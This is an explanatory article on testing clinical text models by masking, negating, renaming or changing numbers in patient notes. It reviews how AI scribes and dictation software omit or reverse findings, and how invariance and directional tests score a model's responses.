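# Masking, negation, synonym substitution and numeric variation as tests of clinical text models

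## Clinical notes, the models that read them, and the four kinds of edit

Clinical text models are programs that take medical free text as input. They extract diagnoses from hospital records, estimate a patient's risk, suggest what might be wrong with someone, or write a summary for the next doctor. One way to test such a model is to change one thing in a patient's note and compare the model's answers before and after. Researchers call the change a perturbation, or an edit.

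Four kinds of edit act directly on the facts in a note. Masking hides a finding. Negation changes a finding from present to absent, or from absent to present. Synonym substitution gives the same thing a different name, and numeric variation changes a number. How a good model should respond depends on the edit. Its answer should stay the same when a synonym replaces the name of an illness, but should often change when a symptom is negated.

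### What a clinical note contains

A clinical note is free text about a patient. A clinician writes it, or software drafts it from the conversation with the patient and the clinician corrects the draft. Many notes follow the SOAP scheme (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), which the medical reference work StatPearls (2024) describes. The subjective part records what the patient reports, including the main complaint, how it began, how bad it is, and earlier illnesses and operations. The objective part records what the clinician observed or measured, including vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, the physical examination, laboratory values and scans. Medications can appear in either part. The assessment is the clinician's view of what is wrong, often with a list of possible diagnoses from most to least likely, and the plan is what happens next.

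Evidence of one illness can appear under several of these headings. Stomach pain is a symptom and belongs in the first part, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign and belongs in the second. Anyone removing a finding from a note therefore has to look for it in more than one place. The assessment may also name the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict.

The text of a clinical note is usually less orderly than its headings suggest. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* (Ford, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) reports that discharge summaries and letters may be in standard English, but consultation notes are hasty and unedited, with hardly any grammatical subjects and few finite verbs. *Linguistic and ontological challenges of multiple domains contributing to transformed health ecosystems* (Kreuzthaler, Brochhausen and colleagues,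 2023) gives an extreme example: "MCP, pale, cld, 90/45, 130/min". A colleague in an emergency reads this as a minimally conscious patient with a pale face, cold skin, a blood pressure of 90 over 45 and a pulse of 130, which together indicate life-threatening shock. Neither the blood pressure nor the pulse is labelled, and the blood pressure has no unit. The colleague would still understand the line if the readings were written as "90/455" and "130/s", because the situation makes the meaning clear. In another setting, someone might take "MCP" to mean metacarpophalangeal, which refers to the knuckle joints.

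Abbreviations of this sort are very common. Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* that "RA" can stand for rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air, and that clinicians in a hurry rarely write out the long form even once. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to clean up 1,618 notes typed by doctors at a neurology clinic. In an average note of about 6,400 characters, the model expanded 15.8 abbreviations, corrected 4.9 grammatical and 3.3 spelling errors, and replaced 3.1 non-standard terms. These figures are approximate because GPT-4 also did the counting.

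Notes also contain many negations, which are statements about what the patient does *not* have. *A Medical Information Extraction Workbench to Process German Clinical Text* (2022) lists their large number, particularly around symptoms and findings, as a characteristic of clinical documents. Some are easy to spot, such as "No evidence of pneumonia". Others contain no ordinary negating word. Kreuzthaler and colleagues give the examples "Pulmones: nihil", Latin for "lungs: nothing", and the German compound "metastasenfrei", which means free of metastases.

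Software-drafted notes begin with the everyday words of a conversation, which clinicians then cut and reword. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) counted 7,576 cases, across 4,114 note sections, in which a clinician replaced an everyday term with the matching clinical one. These were a small fraction of all the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. In most cases, the term's listed clinical equivalent did not appear in that section. Much of this deletion may be harmless trimming, but clinicians do rename and remove terms in real notes as part of their ordinary work.

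Privacy rules keep most notes away from researchers, so many studies use the same source, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Its notes module holds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it. The curators replaced each name or other identifier they removed with three underscores. Models that work on MIMIC notes therefore routinely process text with gaps, though these gaps replace identifiers, not symptoms.

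### What models do with notes

The most basic task is extraction, which means finding the diseases, drugs and test results in a note and the relations between them. Epidemiologists use it to identify patients with a given illness. Ford and colleagues reviewed 67 such studies from 2000 to 2015 and found that median sensitivity, the share of true cases an algorithm finds, was 62% with diagnosis codes alone and 78% with codes and free text together.

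In another task, natural language inference, the model reads one sentence from a note and a second that a doctor wrote, then decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Prediction models use a note to estimate, for example, whether the patient will die in hospital or return within a month. Diagnostic models name the most likely illness. Summarization models can be trained on a PhysioNet dataset that pairs 270,033 notes with short accounts of the hospital stay. The notes average 2,267 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

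Most models that do this work are either encoders or large language models. An encoder turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a classifier maps the vector to one of a fixed set of answers. A large language model writes its answer as text, one token after another, and a user can set it a new task just by describing it. The two kinds can differ greatly in size. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared twelve models, including the encoder GatorTron, with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-3, with 175 billion. Small models with clinical training beat GPT-3 on tasks from hospital notes, but GPT-3 is now several generations old, so that ranking can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026.

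A tester can measure how far an edit moves an encoder's vector, even when the answer doesn't change. With a large language model behind a company's interface, the tester often sees only the text of the answer.

### Why a good score is not enough

Researchers usually grade these models on a fixed test set of notes or sentences with known answers. The grade is the share of answers the model gets right, or a similar measure. This grade can mislead because a model can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient.

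MedNLI, a widely used inference dataset, pairs sentences from MIMIC notes with sentences written by doctors. A model must decide whether the note's sentence entails the doctor's sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), Romanov and Shivade, who built the dataset, report that a classifier given only the doctor's sentence still reached an F1 score of 61.9. Random guessing among the three labels would score about a third. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds; 100 is perfect.)

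Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, traced the clues to how doctors wrote the sentences. For a contradicting sentence, doctors tended to negate the original or declare the patient healthy. For a neutral one, they tended to add a condition that often accompanies or causes the one in the note. A model can learn these habits instead of the medicine, and performance fell when Herlihy and Rudinger kept only the difficult items. This is a particular problem for testing negation, because a classifier that has only learned to associate "no" with "contradiction" can score as well on the test set as one that handles negation properly.

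A model might read a note about a 62-year-old woman with chest pain and an earlier heart attack, and suggest that she is having another one. The pain may have been decisive, or the earlier heart attack, her age, or a phrase that happened to appear with that diagnosis in the training data may have been enough on its own. The model's answer would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from the answer which of these it relied on.

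A second copy of the note, with only the chest pain removed, can help. If the suggestion changes, it depended on the chest pain, because nothing else differs between the two copies (assuming the model gives the same answer each time to the same text). An unchanged suggestion is weaker evidence, because the model may not have used the chest pain, or it may have used it but had enough in the rest of the note to reach the same answer.

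### One note, four edits

A short invented note makes the edits concrete:

> 62-year-old woman with chest pain for two hours. Denies shortness of breath. Has had a heart attack. Takes warfarin. Temperature 37.0 °C, heart rate 80, sodium 140 mmol/L.

Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting, and sodium is a routine blood measurement. "Denies" is the standard medical way to record that a patient says she does not have a symptom, and it does not imply that the clinician doubts her. The note is tidier than most real ones, but it shares some of their features, such as sentences without a subject and a heart rate without a unit.

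| Edit | Before | After | Effect on the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | with chest pain for two hours | with ___ for two hours | Removes it |
| Negation | Denies shortness of breath | Reports shortness of breath | Reverses it |
| Synonym substitution | Has had a heart attack | Has had a myocardial infarction | Renames it |
| Numeric variation | heart rate 80 | heart rate 88 | Changes its amount |

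Masking replaces a term with a placeholder, such as underscores or the "[MASK]" used by Vijayaraj (2025) in *Embeddings to Diagnosis*. The placeholder shows a reader that something is missing, so they could ask for it. Omission, a related edit, removes the term and leaves no trace. The note would then begin "62-year-old woman. Denies shortness of breath", and nothing in it would indicate that she is in pain.

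Unlike masking, which removes information about the patient, negation leads the reader to believe something false. It is also easy to do badly. Changing the first line of the note to "no chest pain for two hours", for example, suggests that the pain stopped two hours ago. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) negated sentences by program in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, and in one of their examples a patient "did not develop hypotension with SBP in the 70s". SBP is systolic blood pressure, and for an adult a value in the 70s is hypotension. The edited sentence therefore contradicts itself, and it is not obvious how a model should interpret it.

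Synonym substitution replaces a term with another that should name the same thing. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are a safe pair because they are the lay and medical names for one event. Other pairs are less safe, as in another example from Moradi and colleagues, where a patient able to tolerate a "procedure" becomes one able to tolerate "therapy". Their synonyms came from software that groups words by the contexts in which they occur, so it can group words that differ in meaning.

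Numeric variation changes a number's value or only how it is written. Raising the woman's heart rate from 80 to 88 changes a fact about her, while giving her temperature as 98.6 °F expresses the same measurement in a different unit. Vijayaraj shifted vital signs and laboratory values by 5 to 15 per cent, a range that includes the 10 per cent increase in this example.

Some of these edits change the facts, so someone has to decide again what the right answer is. Moradi and colleagues did this by hand for edits that could alter meaning, including negation and synonym substitution. They corrected the official answer where the edit had made it wrong and threw out samples that no longer made sense. Because the work was slow, they stopped at 200 samples for each kind of edit on each dataset.

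### Other edits, and where the grouping comes from

All four edits target a clinical fact, changing whether it appears in the text, whether it holds, what it is called or how large it is. Many other tests leave the facts alone and change something around them. The most familiar of these introduce typing errors. Moradi and colleagues used seven character-level edits, which produce errors like "abdomminal pain" and mainly test whether a model can still recognise a word. A slipped digit, like the one in "90/455", is both a typing error and a numeric variation. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, alter the patient's gender or the tone of the text, among other things. A tester can also add irrelevant material, such as a sentence about the woman's holiday plans, and see whether it changes the diagnosis.

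The grouping into masking, negation, synonym substitution and numeric variation comes from Vijayaraj's single-author paper for an August 2025 workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference. The list is convenient but not standard. Four years earlier, Moradi and colleagues used sixteen edits that included negation, synonym substitution, word order and verb tense, but none that targeted numbers. Vijayaraj also labels both masking and negation as "omission", which is open to objection. In the example, a note with the woman's chest pain blanked out would be in the same class as a note that falsely reports she is short of breath.

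## Why a missing or reversed finding is dangerous in a clinical note

Suppose a 28-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with lower abdominal pain. She could have appendicitis, a kidney stone or an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo implants outside the womb and may cause fatal bleeding. Her note contains the line "Pregnancy test negative". For practical purposes, that result rules out an ectopic pregnancy, so her doctors can concentrate on the other two.

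When a woman has abdominal pain, "pregnancy test negative" is a pertinent negative, a finding that a clinician records as absent because its absence bears on the diagnosis. "No ankle pain" may also be true of her, but it isn't pertinent. If the test result is missing from her note, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone did the test. They may repeat it, which does little harm, or assume it was negative because a colleague would have written down a positive result. If "negative" is changed to "positive", she will probably have an urgent scan for a pregnancy that doesn't exist. Changing "positive" to "negative" is far more dangerous, because a doctor who relies on the note may send her home with painkillers instead of ordering a scan.

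### How much of a note records absence

Pertinent negatives help explain why notes contain so many negations. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues ran a program called NegEx on 42,160 reports that more than two thousand physicians at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center dictated in July 2000. The program searched for symptoms, diseases and other observations from a medical vocabulary, and marked one as absent if a phrase such as "no" or "denies" appeared within a few words of it. It marked between 39% and 83% of observations as absent, depending on the type of report. The share was highest in radiology, where doctors often list what they did not see.

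Some findings are mentioned mostly to say they are absent. The program marked 98% of mentions of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as absent, 95% of mentions of fractures, 85% for both chest pain and shortness of breath, and 75% for pneumonia. The figure was 50% for "pain" on its own and only 14% for "nodule". A search of these reports for "chest pain" would therefore have returned mostly statements that a patient didn't have it.

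Physicians checked 813 of the observations that the program had marked as absent and agreed with 97% of them. That figure is a little high because they also counted a finding as absent if it belonged to the patient's past or was only a future possibility. Chapman and colleagues did not measure how many negations the program missed, but it had found only 78% of negations in an earlier test on discharge summaries, so the true shares of negated observations may be higher.

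Most clinical negations use one of a few words or phrases. "No" accounted for about half of all the negations, "denies" for 15%, and seven phrases together for 90%. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (2023) found a similar pattern two decades later in 6,000 radiology reports, where 95% of the negated sentences or clauses began with "no", "without", "not" or "none". Those reports also contained 2,763 negations written as symbols or abbreviations, mostly a minus sign or a blank in brackets, as in "(−) metastasis", which would report that a cancer has spread if the minus sign were lost.

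The note may also be the only record of a pertinent negative. In *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001), their main paper on NegEx, Chapman and colleagues point out that structured databases don't usually index such findings. A hospital database has a code for pneumonia but rarely records that a doctor looked for pneumonia and didn't find it.

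### What silence in a note can mean

If the woman's note doesn't mention fever, a reader can't tell from the text why. It may be that nobody asked about it or took her temperature. Someone may have taken it, found it normal and not written it down. Or a clinician may have established whether she had a fever, but the finding was mistakenly left out of the note.

Researchers who work with coded records have a similar problem, since they usually assume that a patient without a code for an illness doesn't have it. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* (2021) calls the result "hidden missingness" and separates a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which rests on poor information. Deleting "no fever" from a note leaves the next reader with a weak no instead of a fairly strong one.

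When a note doesn't mention a finding, that is still some evidence that the patient didn't have it. *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children* found that general practitioners were more likely to record positive findings than negative ones. This is compatible with Chapman's figures, because a doctor checks for many more things than the patient has. So if a GP's note doesn't mention vomiting, it's more likely that the child didn't vomit than that the child did and the GP left it out, but the GP may never have asked. The same study contradicts the legal maxim that whatever is not documented did not happen.

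How much a reader can infer from an omission depends on who wrote the note and which part of it the omission is in. *Assessment of junior doctors' admission notes* (2017) found that most notes by junior doctors at one university hospital contained nothing about previous episodes, medications or family history. If one of those notes doesn't mention a family history of heart disease, that is almost no evidence that the patient doesn't have one. Most of the notes did mention allergies, but 93.4% of that information was incomplete, generally because the doctors had recorded allergies to drugs but not to food.

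Software that drafts a note from a recording, usually called an AI scribe or ambient scribe, can also leave out findings, because it can only use what someone said aloud. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors near Toronto who had used such software. Fourteen said it left out information that was only implicit in the consultation, such as a gesture. If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen, finds nothing wrong and makes no comment, the recording won't contain that normal finding.

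The cautious policy is to draw no conclusion from a missing finding. The decision-support program in *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment* (2026) helps to assess visual impairment in children. It counts an examination without a recorded result neither for nor against a diagnosis, because the records don't consistently show why the result is missing. A doctor who notices a gap can ask the patient, but a clinical text model usually has only the text.

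### How often findings get lost or reversed

Dictated notes are good for counting such errors because the recording shows what the doctor said. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 notes dictated in 2016 by 144 physicians at two American health care organisations. Speech recognition software produced a first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, and so affect the patient's care, the bill or a lawsuit.

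| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 138 of 217 (64%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 32 of 217 (15%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 17 of 217 (8%) |

Dropped words made up 35% of the errors in the software's output, more than any other kind, and inserted words another 27%. One physician said there was a bile duct obstruction, and the software inserted "no" before it. It also changed an "inadequate" evaluation to exclude a tumour to an "adequate" one, and cut a list of four allergies to one. Both rounds of review missed the omission of "as needed" from a prescription for the opioid oxycodone, so the instruction in the signed note was to take it every four hours regardless of need.

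Zhou and colleagues did not count negations separately, and they warn that their category for short, common words may have hidden how often these errors occurred. The study shows that dictation software can reverse a finding, but not how often it does.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues measured error rates in 450 notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

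They found hallucinations (statements that the transcript didn't support) in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 56 were what they call negations, where the note denied a clinically relevant fact. That is about one negation for every eight notes. They also found 1,712 transcript sentences, or 3.45% of the total, whose content should have been in the note but wasn't, and rated 286 of these omissions as major. Transcripts include greetings and other talk that doesn't belong in a note, so the model must have omitted more than 3.45% of the relevant sentences.

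These totals pool 18 experiments, most with different instructions to the model, and the results varied a lot between them. With one revised set of instructions, which included a line requiring all important negations, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from that line. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline instructions, so independent results are more useful for judging what a clinic can expect.

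Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025, using the same recordings of eight consultations played by actors. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, and normal findings were among the most common omissions. The researchers' example of a hallucination is a note that recorded "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain. Inventing a pertinent negative is a particularly bad error because readers will assume that the patient was asked about the symptom and denied it.

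In one recording, the patient answered "no, no, no, no, yes", and Draper and colleagues suggest that phrases like this could confuse the software. A scribe has to record such an answer as either "denies" or "reports".

Error rates from different studies are hard to compare. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a review of 30 studies of medical summarization found hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and only one of the studies analysed the risk to patients. Notes written by humans also contain mistakes, with an average of one error and four omissions per note in earlier work cited by Asgari and colleagues. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), reviewers rated physicians' summaries higher than the model's for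 both correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

### Are these errors worse than others?

The argument for singling out omission and negation is that these errors are hard to notice and persist in the record. A negation may add or remove only a short word, and an omission adds nothing to the page. The remaining text is fluent, with no sign that something is wrong, and later notes copy the error.

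One word or one minus sign can reverse a finding, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Only 5.7% of the errors in Zhou's software output were clinically significant, and most of the rest were mistakes in ordinary English words.

A missing or reversed finding is dangerous mainly because the note still reads fluently. Anyone could see the mistake when the software wrote "cereal" for "serial", but an extra "no" before "obstruction" leaves a normal sentence. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, likewise says that AI-drafted notes read fluently even when they contain omissions or hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

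Notes often repeat information, so the rest of the note may reveal an error. If a note records no obstruction of the bile duct but includes a plan to open it, a careful reader would notice the contradiction but might not know which statement to believe. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying hallucinations because someone who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. Repetition helps more with omissions, because a second mention supplies the missing information. This probably protects the main complaint, which tends to come up in several parts of a note, better than a symptom that the patient denied once.

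A missing word may go uncorrected even when it is visibly marked. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with question marks and a blank, which the physician is supposed to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found these marks still in 16 of the 217 signed notes, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

Clinicians review drafts before signing them, and review catches many errors. Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors in Zhou's notes from 468 to 41, and physicians then reduced it to 21. But an AI scribe's draft normally goes straight to the clinician, with no transcriptionist to check it first. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reports that clinicians in one medical group thought their scribe was safe provided that someone checked each note. That check can be delayed. Some of Zhou's notes went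 unsigned for weeks or months, and other staff could read them during that time.

Omissions are also harder to review than other errors, because a clinician has to remember the consultation to notice what is missing, rather than just read a statement and judge whether it's true. In Huang's study, 5 of the 17 doctors described trouble with recall when they used a scribe. Zhou's figures are loosely consistent with this, as dropped words made up 35% of the errors in the software's output and 41% of those in the signed notes.

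The premise about copying has the least support. Electronic records make it easy to paste old text into a new note, and a model that summarises earlier notes can't restore a finding missing from them. But Zhou and colleagues looked for the unfilled blanks in the patients' later documentation and found no sign that the omissions had persisted. They had only 16 such notes to follow up. A row of question marks is also easier to spot than an error in a sentence that reads normally, so errors of the second kind may well spread further, though the study doesn't show this.

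How much harm an error does depends mostly on which finding it affects. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 100 visits and concluded that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A typical omission is less serious than a typical hallucination, and the danger of omissions comes largely from how often they happen. Asgari and colleagues rated 17% of omissions as major, against 44% of hallucinations. In Draper's study, the four doctors who graded the errors gave 5.3% of omissions one of the top two severity grades, against 18.8% of hallucinations, but omissions were so numerous that they still accounted for 60% of the severe errors.

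The direction of a negation error also matters, because a false report that a finding is present often leads to another test, which can expose the mistake, while a false report of absence gives the clinician a reason to stop looking. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), for example, a scribe that processed videos of simulated medication histories recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

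The hardest objection is that the four premises don't distinguish a missing or reversed finding from a wrong dose. If a patient takes 5 mg of warfarin a day and the note lists 50 mg, the error adds only one character, the sentence is still fluent, nothing marks the mistake, and later notes can copy it. A tenfold overdose could also cause fatal bleeding, while many reversed findings would do no harm.

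A wrong number can still be easier to notice than a reversed finding. A pharmacist would probably question 50 mg of warfarin because it is far above the usual dose, whereas "denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain" are both unremarkable. Wrong numbers also seem to be rarer in general notes. They made up 3% of the errors in Zhou's signed notes, and *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found dropped words or omissions in the output of all six scribes tested, but no wrong numbers.

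Neither difference holds everywhere. The scribe that missed the prawn allergy also recorded a 145 mg drug as 160 mg, which is close enough to look right. It got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong. Ten of these errors were omissions, one was the reversed allergy, and 16 were wrong drug names, strengths or forms. A test that covered only omitted and reversed findings would have missed most of the errors in these medication histories.

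## How an edited note is scored

Before running a model on an edited note, a tester has to decide whether the edit should change the answer and, if so, how.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

The names for these two situations come from CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out in *Beyond Accuracy*. In an invariance test, the model passes if its output stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is favourable, whose verdict should stay the same when a place name changes. In a directional test, the tester states beforehand which way the edit should move the output, and the model passes if the output moves that way.

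CheckList borrows from metamorphic testing, a technique for checking software when nobody can verify each output. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, the tester checks the relation between two outputs, not whether either one is right. This is useful in medicine, where the true diagnosis may be disputed or unrecorded. In the invented note, two names for the 62-year-old woman's earlier heart attack should lead to the same answer, whether or not she is having another one now. But a model can be wrong about both versions of a note and still pass an invariance test.

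The right response depends on both the edit and the question. The table therefore separates questions about the edited fact, such as "Does she have chest pain?", from questions that draw on the whole note, such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?"

| Edit | Expected answer about the edited fact | Expected diagnosis or risk estimate | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Say that information is missing | Drop the support the finding gave, and ask for the finding if it matters | Directional |
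| Omission | Say that the note doesn't mention it | Drop the support the finding gave | Directional |
| Negation | Give the opposite answer | Move away from illnesses that the original statement supported | Directional |
| Synonym substitution | Give the same answer | Stay the same | Invariance |
| Numeric variation, new value | Give the new value | Move the way medical knowledge predicts, if the change is large enough to matter | Directional |
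| Numeric variation, new notation | Give the same quantity | Stay the same | Invariance |

The last column has exceptions. Heart rates of 80 and 88 are both ordinary for an adult at rest, so raising the rate from 80 to 88 should change the heart rate the model reports but not its diagnosis. Reversing a finding that has no bearing on the illness shouldn't change the diagnosis either. Removing a finding that matters but isn't decisive should lower the model's confidence in an illness, though that illness may stay at the top of the list. An edit is decisive only if it changes the correct answer.

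### A deleted symptom and a denied symptom

If a test accepts only "yes" or "no", a model has no way to indicate that information is missing. When asked whether a patient has a fever, it will probably answer "no" both for a note containing "no fever" and for one that never mentions fever, and the scorer will treat the two answers alike.

In *EVIDIAL* (October 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues examine this problem in 382 conversations about depression, most of them real interviews. In their leading example, a model predicts that someone has no sleep disturbance, although the interview never mentioned sleep. The prediction matches the person's recorded score, so an ordinary benchmark counts it as correct.

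Xu and colleagues classify the evidence for each symptom as absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient. Sufficient evidence can show either that the person has the symptom or that they don't. The researchers then edit the conversations in ways that should produce a particular classification. Deleting the evidence for a symptom should produce "absent", and inserting a denial should produce "sufficient", because the denial shows that the person doesn't have the symptom. Adding a statement that contradicts an earlier one should produce "conflicting", and adding a remark about somebody else's symptoms should not change the classification.

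Under the EviDial rules, text establishes the absence of a symptom only if it covers all the relevant parts of the symptom and the whole period in question. One kind of sleep problem is enough to show that a person sleeps badly, but "I fall asleep easily" doesn't rule out waking at four every morning. If a tester adds a narrow denial like this to a clinical note, the correct response may therefore be "partly answered" rather than "no".

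Human annotators could mostly apply these distinctions, recovering the intended classification in 80% to 92% of edited cases, depending on the kind of error the edit was meant to provoke. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max) did far worse. The best result by any of them on any group of edits was 20 out of 61, and the researchers had set the pass mark at 85%. Some early failures came from mismatches between the instructions and the program that checked the answers, but the models still missed the pass mark after these were fixed. On inserted denials, Gemini then gave the right classification in 10 of 16 valid answers and Claude in none of 5.

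Those counts are small, and the study used interviews about depression rather than clinical notes. The models were also grading evidence, not making diagnoses. But the study shows how much a two-label score can miss. Among the predictions by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-plus that matched the recorded label, between 69.2% and 96.9% lacked sufficient evidence in the conversation, depending on the model and its instructions. Xu and colleagues built the reference for that comparison from the votes of language models, which may be unreliable. When they re-scored part of the comparison against human judgments, the average unsupported share fell only from 81.8% to 79.1%.

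### Why pooled flips mislead

A flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes after the edit. It is useful for one kind of edit at a time. Suppose a tester makes 100 synonym edits and 100 decisive negations, all with yes-or-no questions the model answered correctly before the edit, and pools the results.

| Behaviour of the model | Flips after 100 synonym edits | Flips after 100 negations | Pooled flip rate | Tests passed |
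|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 of 200 |
| Always answers correctly | 0 | 100 | 50% | 200 of 200 |
| Changes at every synonym, ignores every negation | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 of 200 |

The model that never changes its answer has a flip rate of zero, but it isn't perfectly robust, because it passes every invariance test and fails every directional one. The other two models have the same pooled flip rate, although one answers correctly after every edit and the other is always wrong.

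An overall pass rate is better than an overall flip rate, but a model that never changes its answer would still score 50% on an equal mix of synonym edits and negations, and 90% if there were nine synonym edits for every negation. Each kind of edit therefore needs its own score. If there are more than two possible answers, a directional test also has to check what the new answer is. For example, a model that changes its diagnosis from a heart attack to a broken wrist when chest pain is removed from the note has not changed its answer in the expected direction.

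### Checking the expected answer

Scoring an edited note this way assumes that the tester's expected answer is right. Moradi and colleagues found that many automatic edits spoil the text, so the expected answer is often wrong when a program makes the edits.

In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (July 2026), Wu, E and Chen propose ClinMT, a procedure for checking expectations before using them. It applies to structured records, in which age or blood pressure has its own field, but most of it would carry over to free text. They have carried out three of its five steps.

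| Step | What the tester does | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Cites a clinical guideline or similar authority for the expected response | Yes |
| Clinician review | Asks two or three intensive care physicians, and revises or drops expectations with less than 80% agreement | Planned |
| Check against data | Tests whether the expected direction holds in real patients' records | Planned |
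| Plausible edits | Chooses changes of a clinically sensible size and excludes impossible values | Yes |
| Formal type | Labels the expectation as an increase, a decrease or no change | Yes |

Each type has a formula. If $f(x)$ is the risk that a model predicts from the original record and $f(x')$ the risk it predicts from the edited one, then the three types are:

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \epsilon \quad \text{(increase)}$$

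$$f(x') \le f(x) + \epsilon \quad \text{(decrease)}$$

$$|f(x') - f(x)| < \epsilon \quad \text{(no change)}$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ keeps trivial movements from counting as failures. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.01 for increases and decreases and at 0.05 for no change. The "increase" test requires only that the risk not fall by more than $\epsilon$, and the "decrease" test is weak in the same way. A model that never changes its answer would therefore pass all three types of test. That may be acceptable when the edit is a small rise in cholesterol, but a test of a decisive negation must also require a minimum movement in the expected direction.

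A pilot study shows what can go wrong without the two missing steps. Wu and colleagues trained three simple classifiers to predict heart disease and tested them on 61 patients. The classifiers ranked patients fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.849 and 0.900. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. But the classifiers often violated the expectations. For example, when the researchers worsened a sign of heart strain on the patient's electrocardiogram, every classifier lowered its predicted risk by more than the tolerance in at least 77% of cases.

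One of the five expectations was that changing a patient's sex should not change the prediction, and the classifiers violated it in 28% to 87% of cases. But men tend to develop coronary heart disease earlier than women, so there is a medical reason for the prediction to depend on sex. Many of those violations may be errors in the expected answer rather than in the model. A clinician reviewing the five expectations would probably have questioned this one.

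Wu and colleagues also deliberately broke the classifiers by retraining them with the sign of every blood pressure reversed. AUROC changed by at most 0.007, so it barely revealed the fault. Recorded violations of the blood pressure test fell from between 31% and 67% to zero, but only because the plausibility check excluded every patient for having a negative blood pressure. Unless the tester also reports how many cases were tested, this result looks the same as a perfect score.

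Another approach is to show the edited text to doctors. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the gender or the tone of clinical cases and asked whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Ten physicians took part. Three read each version shown to physicians, and none read two versions of the same case. The majority answer to the unedited version counted as correct.

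An edit to a patient's tone might also change the medical content, for instance by making a mild pain sound severe. So the researchers repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. Physicians' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell for all five models, which date from 2024 or 2025, by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

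The comparison with physicians is a little unfair, because the filter selects cases on which the physicians were stable but doesn't do the same for the models. The models' own losses are still informative. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, that an unchanged verdict doesn't prove the two texts are clinically equivalent. Two versions of a case might both call for a visit, but one today and the other within a month.

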